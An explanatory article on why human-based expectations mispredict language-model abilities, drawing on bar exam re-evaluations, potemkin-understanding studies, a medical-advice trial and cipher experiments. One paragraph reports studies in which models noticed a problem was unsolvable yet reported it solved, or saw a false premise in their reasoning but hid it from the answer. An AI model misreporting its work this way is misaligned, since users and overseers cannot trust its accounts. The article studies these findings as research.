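# Assuming a human-like competence profile when predicting what language models can do

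## What it means to expect a human-like pattern of abilities

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The best ones also read images, write software and do research mathematics. Nobody can test such a program on everything, so people watch it do a few things and guess at the rest, usually by a rule that serves them well with other people: somebody who can do a hard thing can do the easy things too. The rule has trouble with cases like the following. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood open since 1859, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. Yet when Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, showed models a picture and asked how many of the coffee mugs at the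 front had no steam rising from them, several models from different companies got it wrong. (The answer is four.)

Anyone who had heard only about the proof would have bet heavily on the mugs. Written out, the bet looks like this:

1. A person who can do A can usually do B.
2. The model did A.
3. So the model can probably do B.

The argument draws a conclusion about a model from facts about people, but it omits the premise that whatever lets the model do A also lets it do B. The same premise about a mathematician hardly needs stating, since the person who writes the proof has eyes and learned to count at about the age of four. A model may produce the proof without doing anything that involves counting objects in a picture.

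A system's *competence profile* is the pattern of what it can and cannot do across tasks, including which abilities tend to occur together. The *human-like profile assumption* is that we can infer a model's other abilities from its success or failure on one task, the way we would for a person.

Assuming that a model has a human-like pattern of abilities is different from believing that it has feelings or a self. People can do either without the other. An engineer who regards a chatbot as nothing but arithmetic, for example, can still conclude from its exam marks that it would do well in an office. The two habits probably reinforce each other. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that people project human likeness onto anything that talks to them in fluent English. But testing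 can settle which tasks go together, whatever one thinks about minds.

People also take one failure as a sign of others. Brooks (2017), in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, describes a customer in a large hardware store who asks an employee for electrical fittings and ends up among the garden tools. The customer will not ask the same employee about bathroom fixtures, which is sensible because an employee who is wrong about one aisle probably does not know the store. Someone who reasons the same way about a language model sees it miscount the mugs and concludes that its mathematics must be worthless too.

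Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject both versions. They think AI is likely to combine superhuman ability with errors few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. An obvious blunder therefore does not on its own show that a system lacks outstanding general ability, and a high IQ score does not justify any assumption about what the system can do beyond such tests. Their argument is a philosophical one about which abilities can vary independently, and only tests can show how much they do so in actual models.

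### Why the inference works for people

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and later studies have repeatedly found it, even between tests as different as vocabulary and pattern puzzles. The correlations are mostly moderate, and psychologists still argue about their cause. Some attribute them to a single general ability, while others, such as Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, see a set of more specific abilities. The dispute hardly matters for everyday prediction, because a correlation is useful whatever its cause.

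Many skills also come in a fixed order. Children learn to count before they add, and to add long before they meet algebra, partly because each later skill uses the earlier one and partly because schools teach them in that sequence. Success on a late skill is therefore close to proof of the early ones, much stronger evidence than a moderate correlation would give, which is why a mathematician who could not count mugs would be so startling. Success on an early skill is much weaker evidence of a later one. In one of Brooks's examples, we confidently expect someone who drives a manual car to manage an automatic, but we would not expect a North American who drives an automatic to manage a manual.

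People also share traits they don't notice, such as having much the same eyes and hands and being able to hold only a few things in mind at once. Exams rely on the limits of human memory. A student cannot memorize every problem ever published, so one who solves an unfamiliar problem has most likely understood something that carries over to the next. Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, summer 2026) that tests designed for humans assume, without stating it, that the person taking them has not memorized large portions of the internet.

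People's abilities are still uneven. A brilliant colleague may have a poor sense of direction, for example. But inferring one of a person's abilities from another is right most of the time, which is enough for the inference to be useful.

### How much one success should change a belief

A small calculation shows what the correlation contributes. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 can do task A and 50 can do task B. The table shows two ways these abilities might overlap.

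| | Abilities correlated | Abilities uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Can do both A and B | 40 | 25 |
| Can do A only | 10 | 25 |
| Can do B only | 10 | 25 |
| Can do neither | 40 | 25 |
| Chance of B, before any test | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of B, after success at A | 40 of 50 = 80% | 25 of 50 = 50% |
| Chance of B, after failure at A | 10 of 50 = 20% | 25 of 50 = 50% |

Somebody picks one person at random and watches that person succeed at A. If the abilities correlate, the chance that the person can also do B rises from 50 to 80 percent. If they do not, the success at A was informative about A and about nothing else. When half the group can do each task, the general rule is

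chance of B after success at A = ½ + r/2,

where r is the correlation, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The correlated column has r = 0.6, hence the 80 percent.

In the uncorrelated column, the chance of success at B stays where it was. If B were a task that 95 people in 100 could do, it would stay at 95 percent. So giving up the human-like profile assumption is no reason to expect a model to fail. It does mean that anyone who wants to know whether a model can do B has to check B directly, or check something that has previously correlated with B in models.

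The calculation also assumes that whoever is being judged comes from the same group as the hundred people. The 80 percent reflects correlations among the people in that group, and a language model does not come from it. To use the same arithmetic on a model, one would have to fill in the table again by testing models.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers begin with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had about 175 billion of them. The developers feed the network a stretch of text with the last word missing, and the network returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives the example of a professor who gave a student "a lower grade than he…", where *deserved* ought to get a high probability and *grapes* a very low one.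 A separate training program then compares the output with the missing word, computes how each setting contributed to the error, and adjusts the settings slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this across enormous quantities of web pages, books and transcripts. Predicting each piece of a text from what precedes it is called *autoregression*.

The resulting model is good at continuing text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers then train it on conversations and on following instructions. Human workers compare several replies to the same request and pick the best, and developers use those choices to train the model further.

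A newer training stage, aimed at reasoning, became standard in 2025, as Karpathy describes in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Through this training, models came to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when a step failed. Models trained this way are called *reasoning models*.

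Nothing in this process ties one skill to another the way a human childhood does. Next-word training rewards whatever helps predict text, and people have written down a lot of algebra but rarely which mugs on a table are steaming. The reasoning stage skews abilities further. According to Karpathy, abilities "spike" near problems that a computer can check, and laboratories build extra practice material close to popular *benchmarks*, the fixed, scored tests that developers use to compare models. Scores then rise fastest where people are measuring. This is an experienced practitioner's account, unsupported by measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, also raise the possibility that such training makes abilities more uneven, and suggest that developers measure the unevenness at each stage.

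A language model's abilities may well be strongly correlated, because one network learns them all from one body of text, and larger networks trained on more text have improved at many things together. But there is no reason to expect the same correlations as in humans.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment that bears more directly on the missing premise. It trains a small network on an artificial task in which the researchers know every intermediate quantity. The network sees a series of boards filled with records and has to predict the next board. A two-step rule sets the probabilities for that board: add up the records in each of five slots, then combine the category of one of those sums with a setting carried over from earlier boards. Predicting well therefore requires that sum. The network did learn to predict, but when the researchers examined its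 internal activity for the sums, they found a version that was accurate for some inputs and off for others. These gaps explained part of the network's prediction errors, though not all of them. A person who could carry out the second step would also be able to add, but this network predicted competently even though its addition only partly worked. Large models may differ from this toy network, but the result shows that the premise can fail even where one skill is an ingredient of the other.

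### From performance and competence to jaggedness

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, the underlying ability. Performance can understate or overstate competence. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell describes a student who could solve a problem but freezes, and another who has memorized the textbook's solution but can't solve the problem once it changes slightly.

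Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, applied the distinction to predictions about machines. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) gave the example of chess programs that beat every human player but could not explain why a move was good, or teach anyone the game except by serving as an opponent. In a 2017 essay, Brooks described the general error: when people hear that a system has performed a task, they credit it with the competence that a person who performed the task would have. If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of the time could produce the caption but could not answer questions at all.

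A current chatbot handles the Frisbee questions easily, and Brooks's description of AI systems as "incredibly narrow" no longer fits. The reasoning is still faulty, because the error never depended on the systems being narrow. If anything, their breadth makes the error harder to notice, since guesses based on the human pattern are now right often enough that people trust them.

The term for the newer situation, "jagged intelligence", came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dates it to a post of 25 July 2024 and observes that a study of consultants had used "jagged technological frontier" the year before. In the post, *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy collected failures of the leading models of that summer. They could solve complex mathematical problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. They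 could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but fail to see whether two circles overlapped. Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, and thought that further work on training could fix the unevenness.

The word was still in use two years later in Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, which states the contrast most bluntly. Mitchell writes that in humans "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that this is not the case in AI. The claim about AI goes further than the evidence. Mitchell's examples show that particular skills which go together in people do not always go together in models, but they do not show that a model's skills fail to predict one another in general.

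*Jaggedness* is unevenness of ability across tasks that people find similar or similarly hard, so it is defined relative to humans. Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric" because people have peaks and valleys too, and a model with the same ones would count as smooth. They propose measuring how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average on each task, and using the spread of those scores as an index. In their two-task illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterize a model, and the researchers intended only to show the method. Still, the visual score moved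 from below the human average to above it in a single generation, so a user who had learned the older model's weak spots would have had to check for them again.

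## The bar exam and other tests written for people

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the result that got the most attention was its score on the bar exam, which US law graduates normally have to pass before they can practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 298 out of 400, in the top 10 percent of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 percent. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the episode is still useful because other researchers checked the result. It is easy to confuse the question of whether the score was right with the question of what a right score would have predicted about legal work.

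### Whether the score was right

The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer written tasks. Researchers from the legal software company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX center ran the exam for OpenAI, and GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a total of 297 and noted that Arizona, which sets a high threshold, requires 273. The most common pass mark is 270, so GPT-4 passed comfortably.

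The "top 10 percent" claim had much weaker support. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not say where its figure came from. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) identifies a likely source. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam mentioned in a footnote to an early draft of their paper that they used a percentile chart from a recent sitting, and the chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, so that chart ranks scores against a group made up mostly of repeat takers.

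Martínez ranked the same 298 points against other groups. The figures are the percentage of each group that GPT-4 outscored.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are estimates. First-time candidates average about 287.6 points, and a standard deviation of roughly 35 fits Martínez's figures. GPT-4 was therefore about 10 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above their average, and in a bell-shaped distribution 62 percent of people fall below that level. About 31 percent of first-timers score under 270 and fail. If we leave them out, 69 of every 100 remain, and GPT-4 beat 62 − 31 = 31 of those, which is 45 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 48 percent,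 but its tables give 45.)

The bottom row compares GPT-4 with lawyers, and its figure for written work is low. Even that figure may be too high. The graders were lawyers, but they did not use the official rubric or have the official training. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers from Maryland candidates who had passed but whose exact marks are not public. Independent lawyers then graded blinded samples and gave the same marks or higher, which is somewhat reassuring. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would have beaten fewer than 5 percent of those who passed. GPT-4 would have failed the exam only if its marks were at least 28 points too high.

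The researchers who ran the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the complaint about the February chart is hard to answer, because it depends only on who takes the exam in February. Other parts of the original result held up. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent right, against 75.7 percent the first time. GPT-4 also remained far ahead of GPT-3.5, which beat only about 2 percent of first-time candidates.

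### What a right score would have predicted

Suppose the score of 298 was exactly right. A candidate who gets three-quarters of 200 questions right will probably get about three-quarters of another 200 from the same pool. This follows from ordinary sampling, which works as well for a language model as for a person.

Clients do not hire lawyers to answer bar exam questions. The exam can be short because people who pass it also differ from people who fail it in ways it does not measure. Those who pass have usually spent years in law school, where they learned to read long documents and notice when two of them conflict. Examiners do not have to test all of these skills, because they only need questions that people without the training tend to get wrong.

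With a language model, several of the assumptions behind this shortcut may fail:

- The candidate has not seen the questions before, or close copies of them.
- The candidate has only a human memory to draw on. The exam is closed-book for people, but Martínez points out that a model effectively takes it open-book, because training has stored so much legal text in its settings.
- The candidate can already do the ordinary things that the exam leaves out. A bar question supplies the relevant facts in a paragraph, whereas a lawyer has to get them from a client.
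- The score does not depend much on how somebody words the request. With a bare instruction to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. With worked examples and a more detailed request it got 79.5 percent. Among people who passed, that is the difference between the 48th percentile and the 82nd.
- The candidate misunderstands things in the ways that people usually do.

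OpenAI's own table of exam results contained signs that GPT-4's abilities did not follow a human pattern. GPT-4 reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, but somewhere between the 8th and the 22nd on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which high school students take. On two mathematics competitions for high school students, it answered 10 of 25 questions correctly on the harder one and 5 of 25 on the one for younger students, though with so few questions the difference could be luck. It also scored 77 percent on the theory part of an advanced sommelier exam. A person who knew that much about wine would almost certainly have experience tasting it, which GPT-4 lacks.

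#### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test questions, or near copies of them, were in the training data. OpenAI checked for it by searching the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question. It found no matches for the bar exam, but it found matches for 39 percent of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test.

*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay from 2023, criticizes OpenAI's check for test questions in the training data because it would miss a question that appeared there with different names and numbers. The essay's best evidence comes from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021, and in further tests it regularly solved easy problems from before September 5 of that year but none from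 after September 12. A human programmer who could solve the earlier problems would be able to solve the later ones too.

Copying probably explains much less of the bar exam result. The exam was from July 2022, according to ABA Journal, and GPT-4's training data ended ten months earlier. The multiple-choice questions came from official released materials, though, so some may have been older. On the LSAT, GPT-4 correctly answered 84 percent of the questions without matches in its training data and 64 percent of the others. If it had been reciting answers, one would expect it to do better on the questions with matches.

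But memory can help even when a model copies nothing. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* points out that bar exam questions resemble each other far more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work. A model that has read many of them can therefore answer a new one with shallower reasoning than a person would need. The model deserves its score, but the score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar dispute.

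There was little evidence of how well GPT-4 did legal work itself. Martínez considers the essays, where GPT-4 ranked lowest, the part of the exam closest to what lawyers do, and cites a 2023 study in which it did worse than the average student on law school exams. These results suggest that the top-10-percent figure overstated GPT-4's ability, but they are still exam results. Finding out how well it could do a lawyer's work would have required testing it on that work. Exam scores could also predict other abilities among models for reasons specific to models, but checking this would require data on many of them.

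### When a few questions are enough

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the last assumption in the list, about misunderstandings, more precise. It starts from the observation that people get concepts wrong in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, and one question about syllables is enough to reveal the mistake.

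In their framework, an *interpretation* of a concept is a rule *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid examples. One rule, *f\**, sorts them all correctly. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually have, including the correct one. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S for which the following is true:

if *f* is in H, and *f* agrees with *f\** on every question in S, then *f* = *f\**.

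So a person who gets the keystone questions right must have the concept right everywhere, and the examiner can stop there.

One example is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. For illustration, we can assume that people get it wrong in only two ways. Some think that neighboring lines should rhyme, and others think that only the second and fourth lines have to. The table shows whether each group would accept a verse with the given line endings.

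| Line endings | Correct rule | "Neighboring lines rhyme" | "Only lines 2 and 4 rhyme" | A possible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, hat, log | yes | no | yes | yes |
| day, tree, stone, sea | no | no | yes | no |
| moon, bread, spoon, chair | no | no | no | yes |

The first two verses are a keystone. Each mistake that people make leads to a wrong answer on one of them, so a person who judges both correctly must be using the correct rule. An examiner wouldn't need the third verse, since nobody in this imaginary population gets it wrong. The model in the last column judges the first two verses correctly but accepts *bread* and *chair* as a rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such an error a *potemkin*, after the fake villages with nothing behind their facades.

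Let L be the set of interpretations that language models can have. The paper shows that keystones are valid tests of models if L = H. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Thetest would also be valid if every wrong interpretation in L produced a wrong answer to at least one keystone question. A model could then misunderstand rhyme in ways no person ever has, and the test would still catch it. But examiners chose their questions by watching people fail, so they had no particular reason to include the ones that would catch a model.

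### How often models misapplied what they could define

To see how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of a concept as its keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers themselves graded the definitions and found 94.2 percent correct.

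After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples as genuine or not, write new examples under extra conditions (an analogy about friendship that includes the word *gravity*, say), and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The reported failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure looks worse than it is because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models got about 27 percent of the classification questions wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

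In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB scheme correctly, then completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized the error. Most people would find that combination very odd, and it shows that a correct definition can be weaker evidence that a model can apply a concept than it would be for a person. It is less clear whether the averages show the same thing.

People can also define things that they cannot do. Many readers could explain that a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines in iambic pentameter, but few could write one on demand. The game theory tasks required, for example, a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A student who understood the concept might still slip up on that. Mancoridis and colleagues reply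 that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they print examples to support this. But they selected those examples for that purpose, and they did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people, so nobody can say how much of the 40 percent is peculiar to models.

A related objection is that defining a concept is a poor test of understanding it, because students can memorize definitions. The researchers therefore required a model to classify several examples correctly as well before crediting it with the concept. Performance on further examples improved only modestly, so the weakness of definitions as a test does not seem to explain most of the failures.

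Another of their tests needs no human comparison. They had each model write an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, did so in about 2 percent and 1.5 percent of cases, respectively.

The newer model o3-mini was very consistent by that measure but less consistent than GPT-4o in another test, so newer training may not have dealt with the problem. In this other test, models had to invent questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent in about 33 percent of cases for o3-mini and 23 percent for GPT-4o.

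All of these models are now out of date. Two studies of newer models found a similar gap, between noticing a problem and acting on it, though neither repeated the potemkin test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, among others, and found that models can notice that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, or about 21 percent, the model identified the false premise in its written reasoning but did not mention it in its final answer. People also sometimes keep quiet about problems they have noticed, so this does not prove that the pattern is unhuman. But evidence of an ability in a model's reasoning is not enough to predict that the ability will show up in its answer.

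### Medical knowledge and medical advice

By 2024, language models could pass medical licensing exams, and many people were already asking them about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, tested whether consulting a model helped. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these scenarios, name the conditions they might have, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

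The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2% | – |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

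The table also helps locate the failure. When the models had all the facts, they named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time, so their medical knowledge was barely a problem for identifying conditions. In the conversations, they mentioned a relevant condition only about 69 percent of the time, a drop of some 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. The participants' lists were only slightly more accurate, so participants were not very good at picking out the right suggestion.

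Most of the shortfall in choosing a course of action came from the models. They were wrong in about 44 percent of cases even when given the whole scenario, and accuracy fell by at least another 12 points when they worked with a person. A reader who knew only the first column would have overestimated them as advisers, because we expect someone who can recognize a brain hemorrhage to know that it calls for an ambulance.

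It is harder to say whether the participants or the models were responsible for the losses during conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the participant gave more later. Some of the errors were clearly the model's. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even an incomplete first message is not simply the patient's fault, because patients do not know which symptoms matter and doctors learn to ask. Doctors acquire medical knowledge and the skill of taking a history in the same training, so an exam can test the knowledge and examiners can assume the skill. A model can have the knowledge without reliably asking the questions. The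 trial had no group that talked to a doctor, so we don't know how much information a doctor would have gotten from the participants or conveyed to them.

Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark to match their scenarios, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well participants did using those models. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right.

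The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios. Developers who test a medical chatbot this way assume that both the chatbot and the simulated patient have a human-like competence profile.

The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared models with clinicians on the interviewing itself, using simulated psychiatric cases. Medical trainees beat the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and experienced clinicians beat it by 37. When the quality of their work was rated, the best models did better than the experts at diagnosis, treatment and expressing empathy, but worse at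 conducting the interview. Bean's results are a reason to be cautious about any simulated patient, but here too the models were weakest at getting the information that an exam question would have given them.

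## Ciphers and word lists: how text probability affects accuracy

A short exam works on people because examiners have seen many people fail. Nobody has that experience with a new language model, so another way to guess where it will fail would help. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed making these guesses from how the model was trained. If we know what problem a system developed to solve, we can predict which other problems will be easy or hard for it, and then test those predictions.

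They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and their first example comes from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, so they have to remember a lot of places. Knowing only how the birds feed, we could predict that nutcrackers have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which are related to them but depend much less on stored seeds. Experiments on the two species found this difference.

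The problem that shaped a system can also affect how it handles a new one. Humans walk upright on a skeleton that evolved for four legs, and many get back pain. The main problem that shaped language models is autoregression, or predicting the next token, mostly in text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar aftereffects when people use such a system to decode a cipher or sort a list. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this as computational-level analysis, which describes the problem a system solves but not how the system solves it.

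Most of the scores below come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and from other models long out of date. They are useful for judging the method, but they do not describe current models.

### A cipher by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at *a* after *z*. The table shows this for the word *stay*, subtracting 26 whenever a letter's position exceeds 26.

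| | s | t | a | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the alphabet | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Shift of 13 | 32 − 26 = 6, *f* | 33 − 26 = 7, *g* | 14, *n* | 38 − 26 = 12, *l* |
| Shift of 12 | 31 − 26 = 5, *e* | 32 − 26 = 6, *f* | 13, *m* | 37 − 26 = 11, *k* |

Shifting each letter of *stay* forward 13 places gives *fgnl*, and shifting each letter 12 places gives *efmk*. A reader decodes either one by counting back the same number of places. Anyone who can decode *fgnl* can also decode *efmk*, which takes one fewer step per letter.

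On the internet, however, a shift of 13 is far more common than a shift of 12. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice brings every letter back to where it started, so the same procedure encodes and decodes a message. Members of puzzle forums use this shift, called rot-13, to post hints that nobody will read by accident. A shift of 12 lacks this property and has no similar customary use. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large collection of web text, for mentions of shift ciphers and checked the results by hand. They found a shift of 13 more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1, the simplest example for a tutorial, and 3, which Julius Caesar used, were also fairly common.

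The two ciphers are *task variants*, versions of a task that follow the same kind of rule but differ in how often they appear in training text.

### Why the answer's own probability should matter

Suppose that a model has to find the most probable message given some cipher text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate message is proportional to the product of two things:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

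The first factor on the right is the fit, or how well the cipher text matches the candidate. The second is the candidate's *output probability*, which is its prior probability as ordinary text, regardless of the question.

Fit alone should determine the answer to a cipher. Only one message matches the cipher text, so every other candidate has a fit of zero, and multiplying that by any prior still gives zero. But neural networks rarely produce exact zeros. If a wrong candidate has even a small fit, a high prior can make it score higher than the right one.

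For one test message, the researchers changed the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" to *owl*. With a shift of 13, *owl* becomes *bjy*, whereas *own* would become *bja*. For illustration, this example gives *own* a prior probability of 0.5 at the end of that sentence and *owl* one of 0.001. These probabilities and the fits in the table are invented.

| How well the model has learned the cipher | Fit × prior for *owl* | Fit × prior for *own* | Winner |
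|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | *owl* |
| Well | 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | *owl* |
| Less well | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | *own* |

In the last row, the letters favor *owl* by 90 to 1, but the overall odds still favor *own* by more than 5 to 1. GPT-4 answered *own*. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as though it carried out this multiplication, not that it actually does so.

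The table contains two of their three predictions. Models should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, because the prior then favors that answer. They should also be more accurate on common task variants, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will have noisier estimates of fit. The last two rows differ only in this noise.

The third prediction is that models will be less accurate on rare inputs, because they may estimate the fit less well for words and names that seldom appear in training. McCoy and colleagues expected this effect to be weaker than the effect of output probability. Neural networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones, so a rare input should lower accuracy only when the task requires some fact about that particular input. The prior of the output, by contrast, affects the answer whenever the model is at all uncertain, which is nearly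 always.

### What the eleven tasks showed

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on shift ciphers, a keyboard-based cipher, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, swapping each article with the word before it, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplying, applying a linear function, and giving the birthdays of public figures. Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for every input. The researchers picked tasks on which the models would make mistakes, because they could not compare error rates without errors. The scores are therefore useful for judging which of two conditions is harder, but they are a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

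To vary output probability, the researchers started with 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices. A small language model replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which turned the sentence about the bridge into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words then produced "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
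|---|---|---|
| **Output probability** | | |
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Shuffled words: 28% |
| Swap articles | Ordinary sentence: 83% | Shuffled words: 2% |
| **Task frequency** | | |
| Write Pig Latin | Most common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
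| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)*x* + 32: 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31: 0% |
| **Input probability** | | |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 21% | Shuffled words: 11% |
| Give a birthday | Often-mentioned person: 99% | Rarely mentioned person: 23% |

The linear functions are perhaps the clearest pair. The first, (9/5)x + 32, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on the web. The second, (7/5)x + 31, has no practical use. Given 328, GPT-4 answered 457.6 for the second function instead of 490.2. A student who can compute the first function can also compute the second.

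The Pig Latin variants differ even less. All of them move the opening consonants of a word to the end and add *-ay*, so that *frog* becomes *ogfray*. They differ only on words that begin with a vowel, where *and* may become *andway*, *anday*, *andyay* or *andhay*. In one collection of web text, the researchers found 68 passages that used *-way* and 8 that used *-hay*. Although these counts are small, GPT-4 was more accurate at writing Pig Latin in the more common variants.

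Reverse alphabetical order may simply be harder than alphabetical order, so the researchers also had the models sort numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 percent of the time in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, as the frequencies would suggest. This rules out a general difficulty with going backward, but not a particular difficulty with reversing the alphabet, which people also learn in one direction only.

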